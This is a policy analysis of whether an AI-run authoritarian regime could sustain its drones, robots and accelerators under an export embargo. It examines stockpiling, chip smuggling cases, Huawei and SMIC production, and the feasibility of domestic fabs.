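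Walking robots are closer to the F-14, in that spare parts can be hard to find. Their joints combine a motor, gears, sensors and electronics in one compact unit, which the maker often designs for a single model. If few other customers own that model, there will be few secondhand parts to buy. A regime that expected an embargo would do better to use wheeled robots and simple drones where it could.

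Drones and crewed aircraft differ as much in repair labour as in parts. In 2013 Iran announced that technicians had spent 45,000 hours getting two old Mirage fighters flying again, StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2018) reports. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than 11 years of one person's work for each aircraft. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars would not be worth a week's work. A regime can also tolerate accidents that an airline cannot, because a patrol drone carries no passengers, although it could kill someone on the ground if it crashed.

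Airliners and fighters last for decades with care, which gave Iran and Russia years to find parts, but a drone fleet's batteries start to fail within a year. A complete cut-off would therefore affect drones sooner than aircraft, though a few lorryloads of battery cells could reverse the effect. Neither country's experience shows what happens when a ruler needs the machines in order to stay in power, because the Iranian and Russian governments did not depend on these aircraft for policing.

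### Robots that repair robots

A regime could avoid a shortage of mechanics like Iran's if robots did the repairs. Docking stations can already charge a drone and relaunch it with nobody present, and a machine that swaps batteries or propellers is not much harder to build. But finding a fault in a damaged control board, or taking apart a robot's hip, requires far more dexterity and judgement.

The repair robots would also need repairs, but this would add few machines to the total. If one robot can look after 50 others, 10,000 machines need 200 repair robots, and those need four more. The types of parts they need are a bigger problem than the number of robots. Repair work depends on hands and forearms, which have many small motors and were prone to failure in Figure's trial. If those hands stopped working after a regime's last skilled mechanics had gone, it could no longer repair its other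 machines.

Automated repair also doesn't produce magnets or battery cells. A robot can move a good motor from a wrecked drone to another drone, much as Iran's mechanics moved parts between F-14s, but the number of good motors still falls. The regime would need fewer people but about as many foreign parts, plus replacement hands for the robots and some computing power to run them.

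## Stockpiles, smuggling and rival suppliers

A regime that can no longer import openly can use up its stockpiles, pay smugglers or turn to a country that has not joined the cut-off. China has stockpiled and smuggled chips on a huge scale since 2022, when the United States began restricting its access to all advanced AI chips. Russia has depended on middlemen and on China since it invaded Ukraine the same year. Both governments still rule through soldiers, police and officials, so their experience is evidence of how goods get through, but only indirect evidence of how long a regime that rules through AI could hold on.

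### Buying ahead of controls

On 2 December 2024 the US government announced a ban on selling China the better kinds of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading accelerator needs. Companies had until 31 December to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of this memory to China before the deadline. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses about eight stacks, so that was enough for roughly 875,000 accelerators. Including earlier sales and other suppliers, China accumulated 13 million stacks.

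Huawei had also built up a reserve of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become processors. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million for Huawei, in violation of export controls. TrendForce reports that industry sources gave the think tank CSIS a figure of just over 2 million. Each of Huawei's 910C accelerators needs two dies, so these were enough for 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators.

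Chinese chipmakers bought machines too. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 14% in 2023 to almost $40 billion, while its total imports fell 5.5%, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*. Equipment imports in October 2023 were $4.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders amid latest US*. The companies also stocked up on spare parts and materials, according to Pan's *Tech war*. By July 2024, the heads of two Dutch equipment makers, ASML and ASM, expected Chinese orders to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese* infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

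Fear of controls was enough to prompt stockpiling. The Chinese memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, which Washington still had not done as of September 2025.

China used up its reserves quickly. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by mid-2026. They forecast that without new supplies, Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 accelerators in 2025 to 300,000 or fewer in 2026. Huawei was trying to equip a growing industry, but a regime that only replaced failed chips would use up its stock far more slowly. With 3,500 accelerators and a 9% annual failure rate, it would need about 315 replacements a year, so a ten-year reserve would be 3,150 chips. At the H100's launch price, they would cost about $107 million.

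Loose dies and memory were useful to China because it has companies that can package them. Most regimes would have to buy finished servers, which are bulkier and easier to count. If a country ordered twice as many servers as it had the electricity to run, a supplier state would also infer that the buyer expected trouble.

### Why warning weakens a cut-off

A buyer who hears of a ban in advance can buy years of supplies at close to normal prices. Sellers have good reason to help, since they are about to lose the customer. Governments still give warning because companies need time to redirect shipments and allies have to change their own rules. Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls six months late or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues, and Japanese equipment makers have used the delay to sell rush orders at higher margins.

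Washington can act without notice, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026. But an order that surprises American companies will probably surprise allied governments too, and companies in those countries can keep selling until their governments follow. If Washington consults the allies first, the news is likely to leak. A supplier state may therefore have to choose between a sudden cut-off that leaves other suppliers selling and a complete one that the regime expects.

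A ruler who plans to seize power with AI can stockpile spare parts before any foreign government has considered an embargo. A ruler who comes to rule through AI without planning to, as in Forethought's scenario of robot soldiers bought in a hurry, may have no stockpile.

### How many accelerators reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

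Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate customers, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000.

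The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on how often the authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. The dealers' figures are also weak. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, where dealers claimed to have stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, but it warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

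Other published estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent checks. Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese dealers partly on earlier work by CNAS, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from CNAS's figure for 2024. The table gives the number of chips of all types, following Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Year of smuggling | Central figure | 90% range |
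|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The regime in the worked estimate needs 3,500 B200 chips, which have about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s. Smugglers brought that much into China every six days in 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. At that rate, they would bring in the equivalent of the regime's 315 replacement chips a year in about half a day. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would need little more than two weeks to bring in enough computing power for the regime's whole system.

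Smuggled chips cost roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At double the launch price, 3,500 H100s would cost $238 million. That might be too much for a poor importer, but a state that exports oil or gas could pay it.

A small country could not simply copy the Chinese trade, however. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and in 2024 reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers there. A state with few data centres would have no such market, and a sudden jump in its imports would stand out. In October 2023 Washington extended its licensing rules to 43 more countries, some of which had begun to trade unusual numbers of chips. The regime might find it simplest to buy from the Chinese dealers, one of whom told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips.

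### Front companies and dummy servers

Most known smuggling starts with an ordinary sale. A company in a permitted country orders servers and declares that it will use them there. Once the servers arrive, a broker repacks them and sends them on, often through another country. If inspectors might visit, the smugglers leave decoys for them to count.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with running such a scheme through Supermicro, a large American server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that they used false documents and staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Epoch AI reports that the case covers about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a front company, of which prosecutors traced $510 million to China in April and May 2025. In October 2026 the FBI's investigation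 led to the arrest of a California business owner accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

The best-known company in these investigations is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it, as the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with the Commerce Department.

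On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. They allege that he used his own companies as fronts to order servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). One defendant is awaiting trial, and Shao and another are fugitives (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

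Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge its former chief executive, Alice Huang, over suspected false declarations about servers, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigators have established that many chips were unaccounted for at one point, but have not publicly established where each one went.

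The December charges also suggest that Epoch AI's total may count some chips twice. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) as separate cases. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro case, the documented total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000. The overlap is probably smaller, because Megaspeed also bought from other suppliers.

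The servers in a single criminal case could equip a regime. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If each held eight GPUs, they contained about 7,300, twice the number required in the worked estimate.

Enforcement does close smuggling routes. Megaspeed could no longer buy from Nvidia after June 2025, and by November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations. This hurts a country that needs more chips every month, but a regime that needed a single large delivery would lose nothing if the police arrested its broker two years later. American officials told CSIS that a smuggler can set up a front company within days, while exposing one can take years. Sellers also do not always vet buyers carefully. Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that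 Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear owner had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia checked the company, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

Stricter rules could make smuggling harder than it was in 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and location checks would make a missing server easier to notice. A coalition trying to bring down one regime could focus its investigators on that regime's agents, but they would still have to find a few thousand chips in a trade of hundreds of thousands.

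### Russia's imports since 2022

Russia's weapons mostly use ordinary processors, memory chips and sensors, which factories around the world make by the million. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned sales of these parts to Russia. RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components, most from American companies. Russia had bought many of these before the ban, but Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western chips in drones and missiles built after it.

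Russia's imports dropped sharply in the first months of the sanctions, then recovered as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates replaced Western sellers. China and Hong Kong became the main route. The Kyiv School of Economics, in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" (the parts that matter most for weapons) were worth only about 10% less than before the sanctions.

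The quantity of goods Russia received may have fallen more than their value, because Russia was paying more for each item. In 2025 economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods had risen 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers of the same goods. If an 87% increase had applied to all battlefield goods in 2023, a 10% fall in value would have meant that Russia received only about half as many goods as before. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different goods and years.

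In October 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the share of defective chips in shipments from China had risen from 2% to 40%. Buyers who cannot complain to the manufacturer have to test each batch themselves and throw away what fails.

People who think the controls failed point out that Russia went on to build more drones and missiles than before the war. Those who think the controls worked reply that Russia got less for its money and would have built more, and better, without them. Both can be right, because the controls made Russia's war effort more expensive but did not stop it. The added expense matters to a government fighting a war on a limited budget, but a regime that builds only 2,000 patrol drones a year could pay almost double for their electronics and hardly notice. Bad chips would trouble it more if it had no engineers to test them, since a drone with a faulty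 controller may pass inspection and then crash into the street.

### A seller outside the coalition

One producer outside the coalition may be enough to remove a chokepoint, provided it can spare what the regime needs. It does not need a large share of the world market.

Huawei is the obvious rival supplier. Its output is tiny beside Nvidia's, but it planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Even if a regime needed three 910Cs to replace each of its 3,500 B200s, it would need 10,500, less than 2% of Huawei's planned output. Market shares therefore overstate the leverage of the United States and its partners over a small buyer, although they are a fair guide to that leverage over a country the size of China.

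The planned figure may be too high, since it is at least twice what Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make without new foreign memory. Smuggled memory, faster progress at CXMT or an optimistic plan could explain the gap. A coalition could try to reduce Huawei's output further by blocking its supplies of memory and tools, but it would struggle to make chips so scarce in China that Beijing could not spare 10,500 for a friendly ruler.

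These figures are for production, and Chinese companies want most of the output themselves. Exports have been small and politically awkward. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US government had just called for worldwide restrictions on the use of Huawei's AI chips. A regime already under an American embargo has much less to lose by resisting such pressure than a government that depends on American trade.

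Huawei sells complete systems as well as chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 accelerators, so about 27 of these systems would hold the 10,500 accelerators. They use more electricity than Nvidia's equivalents for the same work, but that would matter little to an energy exporter.

Software is a more serious drawback. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. According to Patel and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed a new model in 2025 because of trouble with Huawei's chips, and still ran most of its existing models on Western hardware. A regime would have an easier task, because it could choose one open-weight model that already worked on Huawei's chips, have Huawei's engineers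 install it and then leave it unchanged.

Changing supplier also changes which government has leverage. If a regime with Chinese drones replaced its American chips with Chinese ones, Beijing could cut off the regime's supply of chips, motors, magnets and batteries all at once. A ruler might accept this because China demanded less than Washington did, or might stockpile enough smuggled Nvidia chips to avoid relying entirely on Beijing.

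### What held CoCom together

CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, is the longest test of a supplier coalition. It operated for 45 years, from 1949 to 1994, which is longer than a reserve of accelerators would probably last, so a coalition can in principle outlast a stockpile.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, explains why CoCom's members stayed in it. They made almost all of the technology that Moscow wanted. They belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept reminding them of the threat. They also gave up little, since trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10% of their total trade. CoCom met regularly in Paris, and its decisions applied to all members at the same time. This avoided the delays between one country's ban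 and the next that Chinese buyers have used to stockpile under today's controls.

The Soviet Union still obtained restricted technology despite CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls. Members could ask for exceptions, and during the thaw of the 1970s they asked for thousands a year. The United States asked too, and let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped them make more accurate missiles. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold them advanced milling machines, which Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were already breaching the controls by selling similar equipment.

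Moscow also stole technology it could not buy. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were working to obtain foreign technology, setting up dummy companies and bribing customs officials. The Pentagon calculated that in the decade to the mid-1980s these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military power, but it is hard to separate CoCom's effect from that of the Soviet economy. Soviet factories were bad at copying and improving what the spies brought home, and by the time they had reproduced a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

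That weakness would do less harm to a regime that imports finished machines. The Soviet Union wanted to build an industry, which took skills as well as equipment, whereas a regime that smuggles in servers only has to power and cool them.

Members of a coalition against a small regime would lose even less trade than CoCom's members did, unless the regime sold oil or gas that they needed. The coalition's main weakness would be China, which can supply the regime and punish countries that try to stop those supplies. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that spring it also restricted sales of chip-design software. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals.

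## How far a state could make its own hardware

A regime that could not buy, smuggle or stockpile enough hardware might try to make its own. Its chips could be slower, more power-hungry and more expensive than Nvidia's, as long as it had enough of them to stay above its sufficiency threshold. In the worked estimate for a state of 10 million people, that threshold is 3,500 recent accelerators, with about 315 replacements a year if 9% fail annually.

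The foreign help a state still needs depends on which stages of production it takes over. It can assemble imported parts, make older chips, make advanced chips on foreign machines, or make the machines too. Engineers label chipmaking processes in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, although it no longer matches any measurement on the chip.

| Level | Money and time | People and materials | What it could support |
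|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | millions of dollars, months | dozens to hundreds of technicians; imported chips, motors and cells | drones, cameras and server repair, while parts last |
| Older chips | $8.6 billion and about three years for TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan | about 1,700 staff; foreign machines, wafers and chemicals | drone control, radios, simple image recognition |
| Advanced chips on foreign tools | $12 billion planned and over four years for TSMC's first Arizona fab | thousands of workers, some flown in from Taiwan; the same imports, but purer | language models that read messages and direct machines |
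| Tools as well | tens of billions of dollars and decades | thousands of researchers and specialised suppliers | everything, without foreign help |

The assembly row is a rough estimate. The world's most experienced chipmaker built the two example plants, with every supplier willing to help. A small fab with second-hand machines would cost far less than Kumamoto but make cruder chips. The bottom row has no complete example, because no country makes all its own tools and materials. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, describes more than 1,000 production steps spread over many countries, and thinks even the United States would find it extremely hard to do them all domestically.

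Older chips could still be useful to a regime. Some popular drone flight controllers use a 90 nm processor, and motors and power supplies need nothing finer. Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that several military uses of AI, especially computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, was a 28 nm chip that could do 92 trillion simple operations a second, about a twentieth as many as an H100. On that measure alone, about 170,000 of them would equal the 3,500 accelerators in the worked estimate, and they would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling. They could match faces, but their memory was far too slow to run large language models well, so a regime limited to such chips would find it easier to watch people than to read their messages.

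### SMIC's advanced chips

China has gone further towards making its own AI hardware than any other country under export controls. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes advanced chips on foreign tools. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. The best of these are immersion machines, which shine light through a layer of water to print finer lines. SMIC prints still finer lines by patterning a single layer of the chip in several rounds, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra round takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

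SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's phones with its newest process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took the chip apart and found its transistors about as dense as those of TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. The chip uses much more power than its rivals. On one test, Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also places the process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

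SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the yield depends on the area of the die (A) and the number of defects per unit of area (D):

yield = e^(−A × D)

Defects therefore lower yields most on large dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around double TSMC's figure for comparable and newer processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone chip, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies both defect rates to chips of different sizes.

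| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 | Yield at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 83% | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (two per accelerator) | 400 mm² | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (two per accelerator) | 665 mm² | 39% | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 33% | 12% |

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that SMIC's N+3 process will yield too few good dies to be a viable source of data-centre chips. Epoch AI, however, thinks Huawei is already using N+3 for the Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the dies in its newest accelerator smaller because of low yields.

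That dispute is about whether the chips make commercial sense, and a regime could accept much worse results than a business could. To equal 3,500 Nvidia B200s on paper, it would need about 16,000 Ascend 950s, which contain 32,000 dies. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies, so even if only 12% of the dies worked, about 1,850 wafers would be enough. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which makes 1,850 wafers about one day's production.

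### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with the fastest memory does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. According to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, Huawei has brought its next accelerator forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

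Estimates of how many accelerators Huawei makes agree about 2025 but differ widely for 2026.

| Estimate | Year | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, without new foreign memory | 2026 | 300,000 or fewer |
| Bresnick, newest type only | 2026 | 750,000 |
| IEEE ComSoc, from Bloomberg's report of up to 1.6 million dies | 2026 | about 800,000 |
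| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

The lowest and highest estimates for 2026 are similar in how many accelerators China could supply with its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI's later estimate is 240,000. Epoch AI's total also includes 510,000 accelerators that use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 750,000 of a new type, the Ascend 950PR, that probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory. Patel and colleagues thought slower memory was unsuitable for serving leading language models on a large scale.

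Slower memory slows a language model most when it writes, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new token. Reading a long text involves more calculation per fetch. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading, which happens to suit surveillance, where a model reads several thousand tokens for every few hundred it writes. A regime could use these chips for reading and save its scarce HBM for the chips used for writing.

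Chinese memory production is growing fast from a low base. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT, the main producer, would raise the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers in 2026, and would have about 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Chinese memory alone might be enough for Huawei to make accelerators equivalent to about a million H100s a year. That would be only 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

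Manufacturing capacity may be a limit as well as memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to a shortage at SMIC. Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, hoped to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware it competes with Huawei for the same wafers. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to have spare capacity by then. A government that put its own survival first could free capacity for AI chips by ordering SMIC to make fewer phone chips.

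For a hypothetical producer regime in China, meeting its own needs matters more than matching Nvidia. Scaled to 1.4 billion people, the worked estimate of those needs is about 490,000 B200s, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. China already has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, if smuggled chips make up a third of its total, as Epoch AI estimates. Replacing 9% of the 1.1 million each year would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's accelerators with Chinese HBM come to about 120,000 in 2026, and those with slower memory to about 380,000 more. China can therefore probably replace the chips that automated rule would wear out, as long as the foreign machines in its fabs keep running.

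### The machines inside the fabs

Those machines are the weakest part of China's effort. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites China's semiconductor industry association as saying that Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment the country's fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was over 40% for etching and thin-film deposition machines, 25% for measuring equipment, and 18% for lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, became the fifth largest in the world. But in March 2026 Naura's head joined the co-founder of SMIC and other industry leaders in calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

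Potkin (2026) reported in July that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. She relied on one unnamed source for the company's name. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships around 130 a year. Many of the components come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and late deliveries have held back production. The machines still need testing in real fabs, and nobody has published their speed or accuracy.

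A lithography machine also needs other equipment and materials. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical, photoresist, over the wafer and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of these machines. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, and their lasers are generations behind. One Chinese photoresist maker, Nata, passed a customer's tests in 2020 and completed its project in 2024, but had sold little by 2026.

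*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, bases its dates on how long ASML took to get from one type of machine to the next, assuming that China will need about as long. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives a range of 2032 to 2038 for a commercially viable Chinese immersion machine for 7 nm chips, with a median of 2035. This is consistent with Potkin's report, since a company can build a machine years before a fab can make money with it.

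A regime might not wait for a lithography machine that is profitable to run. Suppose each wafer has to go through the machine 60 times, and a Chinese model manages only 50 passes an hour, compared with 330 for ASML's best. The 1,850 wafers in the earlier example would take about 2,200 hours, or three months. Even one machine this slow could print the dies for a state of 10 million people, if it were accurate enough and the state had everything else a fab needs.

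EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, that a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen could generate the light but had not made a chip. More than 3,000 researchers were working on the programme. Beijing wanted chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. These dates have slipped before. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cited reports that Huawei was aiming for volume production with EUV by 2027.

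In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines generate about 600 watts, 40 times as much. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as he knew, had never entered mass production. Ahn works in South Korea, whose chipmakers compete with China's, but the published power figures support his caution.

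Electron-beam writing, sometimes proposed as an alternative to lithography machines, would probably be too slow even for a small regime. It draws the pattern directly on the wafer, so it needs no masks, the patterned plates that other machines shine light through. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* considers it far too slow for mass production. Mask makers already use electron beams, and a modern machine takes about ten hours to draw one advanced mask. A wafer holds around 70 copies of that pattern, so at the same speed a single layer of one wafer would take about a month.

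### Russia's missing fabs

Before 2022, Russia designed its own Baikal and Elbrus processors but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, using 28 nm and 16 nm processes. TSMC stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Taiwan later banned exports to Russia of all but very weak processors. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, could make chips in volume only at about 90 nm and above. Intel had reached 90 nm in 2004.

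Even packaging proved difficult. In 2024 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that more than half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective, and blamed badly adjusted equipment and inexperienced staff.

Russia has repeatedly changed its targets for making its own chips. A draft plan that the press reported in April 2022 called for spending 3.19 trillion roubles, then about $38 billion, and reaching 28 nm production by 2030. In 2023 officials spoke of 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. Under a 2025 roadmap for Russian-made lithography machines, one suitable for 28 nm would not be ready until between 2029 and 2032. By 2025 Russian engineers, with help from Belarus, had finished a machine for 350 nm chips, like those in a personal computer of the mid-1990s.

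An earlier attempt had failed even with foreign help. In the late 2000s the company Angstrem-T bought used equipment from the American chipmaker AMD to make 90 to 130 nm chips. It went bankrupt in 2019 without reaching large-scale production.

Russia has more than 140 million people, a strong tradition in physics and a government that urgently needs chips, but its market is too small to pay for a modern fab. It can also buy finished chips from Chinese traders more cheaply than it could make them. China has invested far more money for longer, and foreign companies kept selling it most kinds of chipmaking tools. Its fabs can also sell to the world's largest electronics industry. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC took in a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 91% of it from China.

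Russia's home-made chips could still run parts of an automated police force. A 90 nm production line is good enough to make chips for a drone's flight controller or a simple radio, but not the accelerators needed to run the AI that reads messages and plans patrols.

### What 10 million people could build

A state of 10 million people could probably assemble its own drones, cameras and servers. It might also make some of the parts that wear out first, such as batteries. The fleet of 10,000 patrol drones in the earlier example uses 36,500 battery packs a year. If each pack stores a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, the state needs about 9 megawatt-hours of cells a year. A large car-battery factory makes that much in a day, so a small pilot line would be enough. The state would have to import graphite and other materials, but it could store those much longer than finished batteries. It could also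 build its own motors using a few hundred kilograms of stockpiled magnets.

Some countries this size can make older chips, usually with outside help. Belarus, with about 9 million people, inherited a chipmaker called Integral from the Soviet Union and still makes simple chips. Israel, with about 10 million people, has a large chip factory, but Intel owns it, and the machines inside come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

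Abu Dhabi tried to enter chipmaking through its state investment fund, which took over AMD's fabs in 2009 and turned them into GlobalFoundries, one of the world's larger contract chipmakers. It announced a fab in Abu Dhabi but never built it. The company's plants are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, so those governments have power over them. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes smaller than 12 nm. If a rich importer with an established chip company could not bring advanced production home while its suppliers were friendly, a regime under embargo would have little chance of doing so.

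A fab would also be a poor use of money. If a $10 billion fab supplied only the regime's 3,150 replacement accelerators over ten years, it would cost about $3.2 million per accelerator, before wages and materials. Stockpiling the same number would cost $107 million in total. The state could recover some of the fab's cost by selling other chips made there, but probably not abroad while it was under embargo.

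### Could AI and robots shorten the road?

These cases all involve human engineers and workers, whom an advanced AI might largely replace. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could speed up physical production as well as research. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, and output might rise tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that such an economy could double in size about once a year with existing physical technology, if all thinking work were automated. Much later, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

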